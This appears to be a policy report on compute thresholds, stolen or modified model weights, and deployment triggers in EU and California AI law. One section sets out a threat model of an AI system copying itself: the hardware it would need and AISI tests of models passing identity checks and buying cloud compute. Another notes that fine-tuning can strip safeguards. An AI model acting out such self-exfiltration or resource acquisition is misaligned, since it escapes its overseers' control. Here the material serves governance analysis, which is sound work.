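### Mass persuasion and automated AI research

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

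The AI's advantage seems to come from presenting a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. An AI running on four Macs would probably keep much of this advantage in a single conversation, since 14.7 tokens a second is far faster than anyone types. Persuading one chosen person, like giving advice, is therefore possible on little hardware.

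Persuading a whole population would take much longer. If each conversation took 5,000 tokens, the Macs would need nearly eleven years to generate a million of them one at a time. Running several conversations at once could speed this up, but the Macs could hardly generate text faster than they process input, which is 238 tokens a second. Even at that speed, they would need eight months. A smaller model would be faster, but might also be less persuasive than the frontier systems in the experiments.

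Automated AI research needs even more hardware. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. Four Macs can run one copy at a useful speed, or a handful more slowly. AI researchers also have to train models to test their ideas, so anyone automating their work would need training hardware too, and a training-only regime controls the larger clusters. Someone could still do small experiments on a few chips, but the regime's limits help most against automated AI research.

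None of these experiments compared a model on a server with a compressed copy on a desktop. Compression probably matters little for advice, because a slightly worse answer is often still useful. It could matter much more for an agent, whose mistakes accumulate. If each of 32 steps succeeds 98% of the time and a failure ends the attempt, the agent finishes 52% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes only 19%. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real agents can often recover from a mistake, but a 2.3-bit copy at home may still fail at tasks the original model completes on a server.

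### Four possible holders of the weights

**An individual** with a few desktop computers has enough hardware to get advice from a model, or to use it to deceive one person at a time. They could also run a long hacking operation, but it would be slow, and each extra target would add days or weeks. They can't carry out mass persuasion with a frontier-scale model. Their best way to make up for scarce hardware is to take longer, and a regime that leaves inference hardware alone doesn't limit how long they can take.

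**A criminal group** can rent servers. A server with eight H200 chips running a compressed Kimi K3 generates 57 tokens a second for one user, about four times as fast as the Macs, and 800 to 900 a second in total for 64 users. One attack therefore runs somewhat faster, and dozens can run at once. At the 64-user rate, the server could also generate the million conversations in a little over two months.

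The group could also save time by dividing its tokens among several attempts run in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on the five benchmarks where they made the comparison, ten short attempts were on average at least as likely to include a success as one long attempt with the same total number of tokens. With ten machines, the group would finish in about a tenth of the time. This may not work for a task like The Last Ones, though. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as its budget approached 100 million tokens, and ten attempts sharing that budget would get only 10 million each.

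Money is unlikely to stop a group like this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of an evaluation run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum at under $60. A group running its own copy of the weights might pay more because it would use its servers less efficiently. But even the 32 H100s that can run the original Kimi K3 cost about $1,500 a day to rent. The group's main problem is that a cloud provider can ask who it is and cut it off, and some criminals already avoid this by breaking into other people's cloud accounts.

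**A state with its own data centres** has enough chips to make stolen weights dangerous. With 10,000 H200s running at the speed above, it could generate the million conversations in about 80 minutes. Its supply of chips matters mainly in competition with other states. A government that steals a model but has a tenth of its rival's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies, which could leave it well behind in automated AI research. The training-only regime would weaken this limit, because the state could buy as much inference hardware as manufacturers would sell it.

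**An AI system running copies of itself** must first find hardware, because it can act only while some machine is running it. A person with stolen weights can still plan with the computer off. Ordinary hacked computers would be of little use for a frontier-scale model. Just storing Kimi K3's original weights would take about 49 top gaming GPUs with 32 GB of memory each, and sending data between them over the internet for every token would be very slow. A capable server could run dozens of copies, but the system would have to steal access to it or earn enough money to rent it.

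AISI has tested some of the skills this would take, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access to those machines.

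The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete many of them in sequence undetected. AISI therefore considered models unlikely to succeed in practice. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without instructions. Its figures stop in 2025, before Mythos Preview and other models with much stronger hacking skills. Those skills could make it easier to take over servers, so the old results are a weak guide to the abilities of the newest models.

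Scarce hardware limits an individual who wants to run a large operation and an AI system that can't get hold of servers. It also restricts how much a criminal group can do at once, but it doesn't stop a state or anyone who needs only a few good answers. These limits may weaken as tokens get cheaper. Premise 5 is therefore too weak to make a leaked model safe, although it can delay the harms that need the most computation.

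## Changes made to a model after it is released

Someone who has a model's weights can also change the model by training it further, surrounding it with useful software or combining it with other models. Caps and triggers both depend on the second half of premise 4, which is that such changes add little.

### Four ways to change a finished model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GLM-5, 1% would be about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning can also remove a released model's safeguards.

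Further reinforcement learning changes the weights too, and the compute it takes varies widely. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute than their predecessors. Training for one narrow skill takes far less. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) describes training an open model with 8 billion parameters to solve path-finding puzzles, which took about 60 hours on up to 16 Nvidia A100 chips. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed only about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Sixteen A100s have the arithmetic speed of about five H100s, too little to require registration under MIRI's draft treaty.

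Adding tools and surrounding software, often called a scaffold, does not change a model's weights. The software might let the model search the web, run programs, keep notes or split a job among several copies of itself. This can require no training compute, although the model may then use much more compute on each task. Some tools work better after a little fine-tuning, which takes perhaps 0.01% to 0.1% of the compute used in the original training.

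People can also combine a model with others, such as a second model that checks its answers or a stronger one that plans its work. This needs no training if the other models already exist. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, fine-tuning a model to check answers took about 0.05% of the original training compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a higher score on a mathematics test with a better ability to look up facts. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

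1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Make the change and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a similar model would need to perform as well without the change.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example uses two versions of GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. The smaller version, with 6 billion parameters, wrote 100 answers to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the model chose the best. Together they outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version, which had ordinary fine-tuning and answered each problem directly. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was at least 26.

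The table gives this result and some others from the survey.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of original training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
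| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two easier tests, over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |
| LATS: software that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
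| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they have little confidence in any single figure. Extrapolating from a simple curve gave Minerva, combined with majority voting, a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test, and they call some of these estimates implausibly high. A gain of 20 also doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training compute, because more training helps with almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic.

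These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Many of the models in the survey had received little post-training, so easy improvements remained. Developers now do much of this work before release, so someone who downloads the finished model can't get the same gain by repeating it.

### Evidence from newer models

Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning models in 2025. It fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA, a science test. Across GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, early reasoning models improved by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given, while using less than 20% more.

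Part of that gain came from longer answers. Epoch separated this effect from the rest of the gain by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and found that the two contributed about equally. The effects multiply, so a total gain of 10 would mean a little over 3 from each. All these estimates are uncertain, because Epoch had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. The gains were largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

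OpenAI and Anthropic made these changes to their own models, but outsiders can do similar work. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using about 0.02% of the compute that Alibaba had spent on the base model. R1 didn't exist when Alibaba released the base model, so nobody could have tested the effect of this distillation at that time.

Software built around a model can still improve the performance of recent models a lot, although it helps the best ones less. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model wrote software to help a weaker one with a set of reasoning problems, which produced large and reliable gains over 72 runs. The stronger model worked out the structure of a task once and built it into the software, and the weaker model handled whatever the software couldn't. Gains were smaller when the weaker model was already good, because it made fewer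 correctable mistakes and the software could spoil answers it would have got right. The software also helped less with the hardest problems, such as working out what one person thinks another believes when someone is lying.

A user needs the stronger model only while it writes the software. If the company later closes the user's account, the user can keep running the software with an open-weight model. It is unknown how useful this would be for a dangerous task, since the experiments covered reasoning problems with clear answers.

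Developers can try to train the benefits of such software into the model itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this and found that trained models of the same size still performed worse than the original model with its software. The gap narrowed or closed when the trained model was larger or reasoned for longer, or when the software was simpler. A gap is expected in theory because a model that answers briefly can do only a limited amount of computation, whereas software can call it repeatedly to carry out a long search. The proof of this depends on an unproven assumption in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A regulator who tests a model without the software that people will use with it may therefore underestimate what it can do.

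A change that takes a tiny fraction of the original compute can greatly improve a model at particular tasks, so the second half of premise 4 is false as a general claim. A weaker version is more plausible, namely that an outsider with little compute will struggle to improve a model that its developer has already trained thoroughly, at least until somebody invents a new method. Reasoning was such a method, and it improved many abilities at once.

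### Defences built in during training

A developer could try to make a model resist dangerous changes after release by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without material related to biological threats. The filtering didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities, and the models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

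Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the training formula, roughly an eight-thousandth of MIRI's post-training limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an attacker with far more compute, though such an attacker might struggle to find enough relevant text. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because it is hard to remove hacking skills from a model without making it worse at ordinary programming.

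The other approach is to train the model to withstand later tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights to make the attacks less effective. Their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the tests could defeat this defence and a similar one. A defence that works only against attacks its designers expected does little to protect published weights, because attackers can keep trying in private for as long as they like.

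Filtering has the better record so far, and it suits a training trigger because an authority could require it before a run starts. But neither approach controls the software that people put around a model. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning defeats controls inside the model, while controls on the platform that runs it can persist. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware doesn't have to use such a platform.

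### How the rules treat modifiers

If a company modifies someone else's model, a regulator has to decide whether the result is a new model and who is responsible for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sensibly give a modifier a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To judge this, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

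A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models that EU law classifies as posing systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

Modifiers above the one-third line generally have to document only their own changes and the data they used. If the original model was in the top tier, they must also notify the Commission and take on that tier's safety duties. The guidelines aren't binding and describe the line as indicative, so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant. The guidelines give no other way to measure significance.

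The one-third threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any changes the original provider makes after the large pre-training run, even after release, count as part of the same model. The provider stays responsible for them, however little compute they use. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the Commission would decide case by case who counts as the modifier, based partly on who controls the weights.

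The Commission chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute to use on a larger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. The relative limit is fair to modifiers, but it lets the most capable models, which usually took the most compute to train, undergo the largest changes before anyone new becomes responsible.

California's SB 53, by contrast, counts later fine-tuning towards the model's total, while MIRI's draft treaty has a separate limit for post-training.

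### A modification worth 0.3% of the original training

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases its weights, and another company fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning takes about 0.3% as much compute as the original training.

| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 with a third of the original, or 10^25 | At 1% of the line |
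| California SB 53 | The total, 3.01 × 10^25, with 10^26 | At 30% of the threshold |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^23 with 10^23 | At the limit but not over it |

None of these comparisons measures what the model has learned, so the numbers would be the same whether the company had taught it to write better customer emails or to plan laboratory work with viruses.

Distilling DeepSeek-R1's reasoning took far less than 10^23 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the company could use almost 10^25 FLOP for the modification without becoming a provider. That is nearly enough to put a model trained from scratch into the top tier. The reasoning training that Epoch measured probably took less than 20% of the original compute, so it too would have stayed below the EU threshold if an outsider had done it. Adding 20% to this model's training compute would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed MIRI's limit.

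Successive modifications create another gap. If four unrelated companies each add 30% of a model's original training compute, the total more than doubles, but none of them crosses the one-third threshold.

A lower limit would be hard to enforce because, as Ansari points out, regulators rely on self-reported figures for fine-tuning too. Rahman left fine-tuning and reinforcement learning out of his simulations because he considers them easier than pre-training to spread across separate sites, and so not the hard part for someone hiding from a regulator. Many useful modifications can also be made on a single unregistered machine.

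### Regulating downstream developers

Imposing full duties on everyone who modifies a model would be unworkable. Many modifiers are small companies, researchers or hobbyists who couldn't carry out a serious safety evaluation, and most of their changes are harmless. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that small modifiers shouldn't face an undue burden (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*). The Commission admits in its guidelines that few modifications may currently cross the one-third threshold. It expects more to do so as people use more compute to modify models, and says it may change its approach.

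Although this is a good reason not to impose the same duties on everyone, it doesn't justify measuring a modification only by its compute. People who modify a model usually know what the new training data is for, so a rule could exempt ordinary fine-tuning and still require testing when someone deliberately trains a capable model on, for example, methods for growing viruses. Honest companies could follow such a rule without much trouble, but it would do little about people who modify a model in private and don't intend to report it.

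Ansari describes a proposal by Williams and colleagues for a staged approach to downstream developers, who build on someone else's model. Governments would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, and regulate downstream developers directly only later. The original developers are fewer and easier to find, and they can test a model before anyone else has it.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. This safety buffer leaves room for improvements people make after release. A regulator could build the same margin into a training compute threshold. If cheap changes improved performance on the tasks that matter as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, the threshold would have to be ten times lower. A new method with a larger gain could still exceed the margin.

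The EU also has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. Under these rules, a company that substantially modifies a system can become responsible for it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, and that the high-risk rules won't apply until late 2027 or 2028. The rules depend on what a system is for and how it has changed, which is closer to the risk than a FLOP count. But they apply to companies that put systems on the market or use them in regulated settings, so they don't cover someone who modifies a model at home to commit a crime.

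## Rules triggered by the scale of deployment

A regulator could also impose duties when a model has many users, earns its developer a lot of money or takes a lot of compute to run. These triggers come later than a training threshold. Heim and Koessler note that a developer that knows its training compute in advance can tighten security during the run. But nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

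### What each trigger counts

| Trigger | What it counts | Who could measure it | How the count can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users | People with an account who use the model in a given month | The company running the service | Some people have several accounts, and some services don't require one |
| Business customers | Companies whose account gives them access to the model | The company selling access | One customer may pass the model on to millions of people |
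| Revenue | The developer's yearly income from all sources | Accountants and tax authorities | A new company, or one that gives its models away, may have very little |
| Total inference compute | All the operations used to run the model over some period | Each company that runs the model, for its own share | Nobody sees the total for a model with many hosts |
| Compute per task | The operations used on one job | The company running the model, if it knows which requests belong together | A user can split the job among several accounts |
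| Copies running at once | Instances of the model working at the same moment | Whoever operates the servers | One set of weights can serve dozens of users |

Revenue is the only trigger with a long-established system of outside checks. For the others, a regulator would depend mostly on figures from the companies that run the models.

### User numbers in EU law

The EU AI Act has a top tier of duties for models with systemic risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission can itself place a model in this tier even if it is below the training-compute threshold. To do so, the Commission must find, based on criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities.

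Two of those criteria concern users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, quotes both. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the law gives no threshold.

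Reaching 10,000 business users therefore creates a presumption on only one criterion, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment before the model enters the top tier on that basis. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* mentions other factors, such as the training data and the model's autonomy. In its guidance on agents, the AI Act Service Desk says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission could thus designate a model that took little compute to train but works unusually well as an agent.

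The phrase "made available" could also distort the count. If a cloud platform with 10,000 European business customers adds a model to its catalogue, it has arguably made the model available to all of them, even if only three try it. A company that downloads the weights without registering anywhere isn't counted.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the training threshold to matter more in practice than these discretionary powers. The Commission has limited staff and can use the threshold to decide which models to examine. To use Annex XIII, it first has to notice a model that deserves attention.

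The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users for online platforms. It is an imperfect precedent for AI because one company usually runs a platform and can count its users, while dozens of unrelated companies may offer the same AI model, and many of their customers don't know which model they are using.

### How to count a model's users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. The definition excludes people who only read an article the chatbot wrote, since counting them would make nearly everyone on the internet a user of every major model.

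They propose that every large provider report three monthly figures for each model it offers:

- registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- internet addresses that did the same without an account
- customers who sent more than that number through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model

Providers probably record most of this already. The authority would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect that a reporting threshold in the thousands of users would cover hundreds of providers, while a model's reach might matter to its systemic risk only at millions of users. Since nobody knows the current numbers, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

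People who use a model through an API customer are the hardest to count. If a bank uses one API account to run an assistant for 3 million people, the model's provider sees one user. Under the proposal, the bank must also report its assistant's users, which brings the total to 3,000,001. Röttger and colleagues consider such double counting negligible. It could be larger when people use the same open-weight model through several companies, because no company can tell that another has already counted them.

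A developer could also keep each model's user count down by releasing new versions often. The Act regulates individual models, so if the authority treated each monthly update as a new model, users could spread across many versions without any one version reaching the threshold. The authority would need a rule for grouping similar versions.

Public data can't replace these reports. Downloads and online mentions show interest in a model, but not how many Europeans used it last month. Monthly surveys would be expensive, and people often can't name the exact model a service uses.

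Röttger and colleagues designed their measure for harms that grow with popularity. A slight political or cultural bias may hardly matter in one conversation but could shift public opinion over millions, even if the model is far from the frontier. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A user threshold is a reasonable way to find influential models, but it would do poorly at finding dangerous ones. Some duties in the EU's top tier, such as protecting weights, would also do little about bias.

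### Revenue tests and the case for regulating companies

California's SB 53 combines a revenue test with its training threshold. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025). Affiliates' revenue counts, so a parent company can't avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

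Smaller developers of such models still have to publish basic information about them and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. They send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's approach is very light-touch and much narrower than its vetoed predecessor's.

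The revenue test depends on the company rather than the model. If two companies trained identical models, one with revenue of $600 million and the other with $400 million, only the first would have the full duties. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would meet the threshold through its car sales. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers would not. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would have the full duties only from 2028.

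The test spares companies that may not be able to afford elaborate safety work. But California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check.

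The argument for regulating the developer as a whole is that its models keep changing. A developer may retrain a model, give it better software or let it reason for longer, and a regulator that looks at one model at a time has to decide after each change whether the duties still apply. Duties on the company continue through these changes and can also cover a model that only its own staff use, which would have no customers to count. Covering internal use helps guard against the secret rounds of improvement that Ord worries about, and SB 53's reports on internal use are a step towards that.

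Regulating companies works best when there are few of them. Caputo thinks EU regulators already rely implicitly on knowing who the leading developers are. If progress came to depend less on pre-training, he argues, many more companies might reach the frontier, and regulators would struggle to watch them all. Regulators could then monitor the main methods of improving models, or assess similar models as a group. He also suggests that inference chips might become the new scarce resource that keeps the industry concentrated and gives regulators something to control. A regime that restricts only training compute would give up control over inference chips.

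Duties on developers still don't reach other people who run copies of a published or stolen model.

### Adding inference to the total

Other proposals keep compute as the measure but include the compute used after training. The most complete definition is in *Keep the Future Human*, which defines output compute as all the computation that could have affected a given output, including the training of every neural network involved. If an agent combines five models that each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its output compute is at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although none of the models reaches the EU threshold alone.

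For a single answer, however, the inference part is too small to matter. Even a 10-million-token answer from GLM-5 adds only one part in 8.5 million to its pre-training compute. A threshold on this total would hardly distinguish a model that answers immediately from one that reasons for days.

The total compute a model has used for inference since its release would mostly measure its popularity. GLM-5 would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion tokens, roughly what the hosting company Fireworks processes in a day across all its models. It would then move into a higher tier without being able to do anything new.

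A government could instead require cloud providers to report any model that has used more compute for inference than for training. GLM-5 would reach that point after the 85.5 trillion tokens calculated earlier, and Trinity Large, which was trained on less text, after 51 trillion. The rule would therefore let models trained on more text process more tokens before being reported, although more training usually makes a model better. The threshold would also be easy to stay under, because if ten cloud companies each handled a tenth of GLM-5's traffic, the model could process 855 trillion tokens before any of them had to report it. Providers would also need to know the training compute of models they didn't build.

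Measuring inference compute is also difficult. A provider can easily see how long a customer rents a chip, but chips are often much less busy in inference than in training, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note. A provider that assumed an H100 answering one user was running at full speed could overestimate the compute more than a hundredfold.

A limit on compute per task would more directly target what makes a model more capable, but ordinary work can also use a lot of compute. A limit of 10^18 FLOP would allow GLM-5 to use 12.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that agents use millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, so many software companies would exceed the limit every day. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes compute per answer as useful in principle but perhaps impractical, because developers rarely publish the figures.

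A rule that counts copies has to define a copy, since one set of weights on one server can hold 64 conversations at once. A limit on operations per second avoids this problem. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of 10^20, which is very high for controlling the number of copies. Even if a regulator applied the limit to a company's total operations, the company could run about 62 million copies of GLM-5, each writing 20 tokens a second.

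*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warns that whether a model crosses a threshold that includes deployment would depend partly on how people use it. It suggests keeping a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained to benefit from a lot of inference. Developers would know before release whether their models qualified. But post-training for long reasoning is now common, so the lower threshold would apply to most leading models.

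### Combining training and inference in one score

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. The logarithm of 10^26 is 26, so each tenfold increase adds one point before weighting, however large or small the starting number. This keeps training from swamping inference. A simple version is:

score = log(training FLOP) + k × log(inference FLOP per task)

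The weight k is the number of tenfold increases in training compute that a tenfold increase in inference is worth. The table compares two hypothetical models for three illustrative values of k.

| | Large model, short answer | Small model, long task |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 500 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
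| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 50 million |
| Inference compute per task | 10^15 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP |
| **Score with k = 0.5** | **33.5** | 33.0 |
| **Score with k = 0.7** | 36.5 | **36.6** |
| **Score with k = 1** | 41.0 | **42.0** |

The large model scores higher than the small one if k is below two-thirds, and lower if k is above it. The existing evidence isn't enough to determine which is the case. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for most language tasks imply values between 0.5 and 1, and the rule of thumb in Ord's earlier work is 0.7. Two regulators with the same evidence would therefore disagree about which model is more worrying if one chose 0.5 and the other chose 1.

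The score also varies between users. If someone asks the small model for a 1,000-token answer, its score at k = 0.7 falls from 36.6 to 33.3. A threshold of 35 would then cover the model for some users but not for others. To avoid this, a regulator could calculate the score at the largest budget the provider allows, but a published model has no such maximum.

A weighted sum may be the wrong formula in any case. In a simplified theory by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, a larger model has a better chance of applying a skill successfully at each reasoning step, and the chance of at least one success grows with more steps, as it does with repeated attempts. If a small model has a 1% chance per step and a large one 2%, their chances after 50 steps are 39.5% and 63.6%. More reasoning therefore increases the larger model's advantage on hard skills, whereas a weighted sum adds the same amount for both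 models. The theory also implies that some tasks need a capable base model, however long it reasons. A regulator would need different weights for different tasks, and would have to know what each user was doing.

### Four cases

Consider four ways of using a model:

- A company runs a closed chatbot with 100 million users, 50,000 business customers and several billion dollars in revenue.
- A start-up with little revenue trains a small model below every legal threshold, then has many instances of it on a rented cluster spend billions of tokens on a few hard problems.
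- Five thousand people download a published model and run it on their own computers.
- A thief runs stolen weights on one machine at home.

The table shows whether each trigger would apply, assuming that commercial providers report honestly.

| Trigger | Popular closed chatbot | Small model with enormous test-time compute | Published model run privately | Stolen weights on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
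| Registered users | Yes | No | No | No |
| Business customers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Revenue | Yes | No | Only to the developer, if it is rich enough | Only to the victim of the theft |
| Total inference compute | Yes | Probably not, because a few problems use little in total | No, because nobody reports it | No |
| Compute per task | For long agent tasks | Yes, if the cloud provider can link the requests | No | No |
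| Copies running at once | Yes | Yes, if the limit is low and the provider can count them | No, because each owner runs only one or a few | No |
| Weighted score | Yes | Depends on the weights and the provider's records | Training part only, through the developer | Training part only, through the victim |

The popular chatbot meets nearly every test, but a model that large would probably exceed the training thresholds anyway. Counting users is most useful when a company offers a cheaper model that falls below those thresholds but reaches millions of people. Measuring compute per task is the most useful addition for the small model, but it stops working if the start-up buys its own inference hardware, which a training-only regime lets it do without registering.

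In the third case, no trigger applies to the people running the model. Even if someone could add up their use, the total would be small. Five thousand desktops, each running GLM-5.2 continuously at 17.7 tokens a second, would take about 31 years to match the compute used to pre-train the model. Röttger and colleagues exclude private use from their proposal because it adds so little to user numbers and would be impractical to report. This makes sense for harms caused by mass influence, but not for harms that one person can cause with a few useful answers from a model. Ansari likewise bases his ratings of inference controls on commercial providers, and treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage.

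Published models reach user thresholds through the companies that host them, but this may happen too late. If a model reaches 10,000 European business users six months after release, the Commission can impose duties on the developer, but the developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

Thresholds designed for commercial services are also far above what a criminal needs. A million persuasive conversations of 5,000 tokens each would take GLM-5 about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/17,000 of its pre-training compute. A cloud provider that reported models only when their inference compute exceeded their training compute would therefore not report the model used for these conversations. A threshold low enough to cover the criminal would also cover many ordinary businesses.

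## Controls on cloud services and on chips that run models

A government that wanted to control inference could impose duties on cloud providers, which have records of the people who run models on their servers. People who run models on their own machines usually leave no such records, so reaching those machines would require controls inside the chips. A training-only regime imposes neither these duties nor these chip controls.

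### What cloud providers could do

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want governments to use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A handful of large providers serve many AI companies, so a regulator could deal with the providers and leave most customers alone. Each provider would have four jobs:

- Security: protect the buildings, machines and networks that hold customers' models.
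- Record-keeping: store data on who rented which hardware and for how long, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- Verification: check who customers are, and whether their computing matches what they declared.
- Enforcement: limit or cut off a customer who breaks the rules, or refuse service until the customer has the right licence.

Heim and colleagues would let providers keep most records private and give them to the government only when they suspect a violation or receive a legal order. Very large training runs might call for automatic reports.

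Providers already have much of the necessary data. For billing and maintenance, they record names, payment details, internet addresses, the hardware each customer rents and the hours it runs, and often power use and traffic between machines. For customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest the stricter checks that banks use on risky clients to identify the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Thorough checks are practical because there are few such customers.

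A provider can also calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute without looking at any code, by multiplying the speed of the rented chips by the time rented. Thirty-two H100s running at full speed for 30 days could perform at most 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 8% of MIRI's proposed cap on training runs. The provider can therefore tell from its billing records that this customer hasn't pre-trained a frontier model, although the same 32 chips can run the original Kimi K3 all month.

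### Why inference is harder to supervise

A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, so a cloud provider has time to notice it, ask questions, and stop it before the model is finished. Harmful inference may need only one server for a few days, and nobody can take back an answer once the user has it.

A single server running a model is also hard to tell apart from many others. Eight H200s can run a compressed Kimi K3, but they have only about 1% of the computing power that triggers the American export rule of November 2026. Ordinary businesses often rent servers of that size, and bank-style checks on all of them would be expensive. Inference is also easier than training to split among providers. Heim and colleagues think a developer would struggle to divide a frontier training run among enough providers to stay below a reporting threshold, but inference jobs are already separate.

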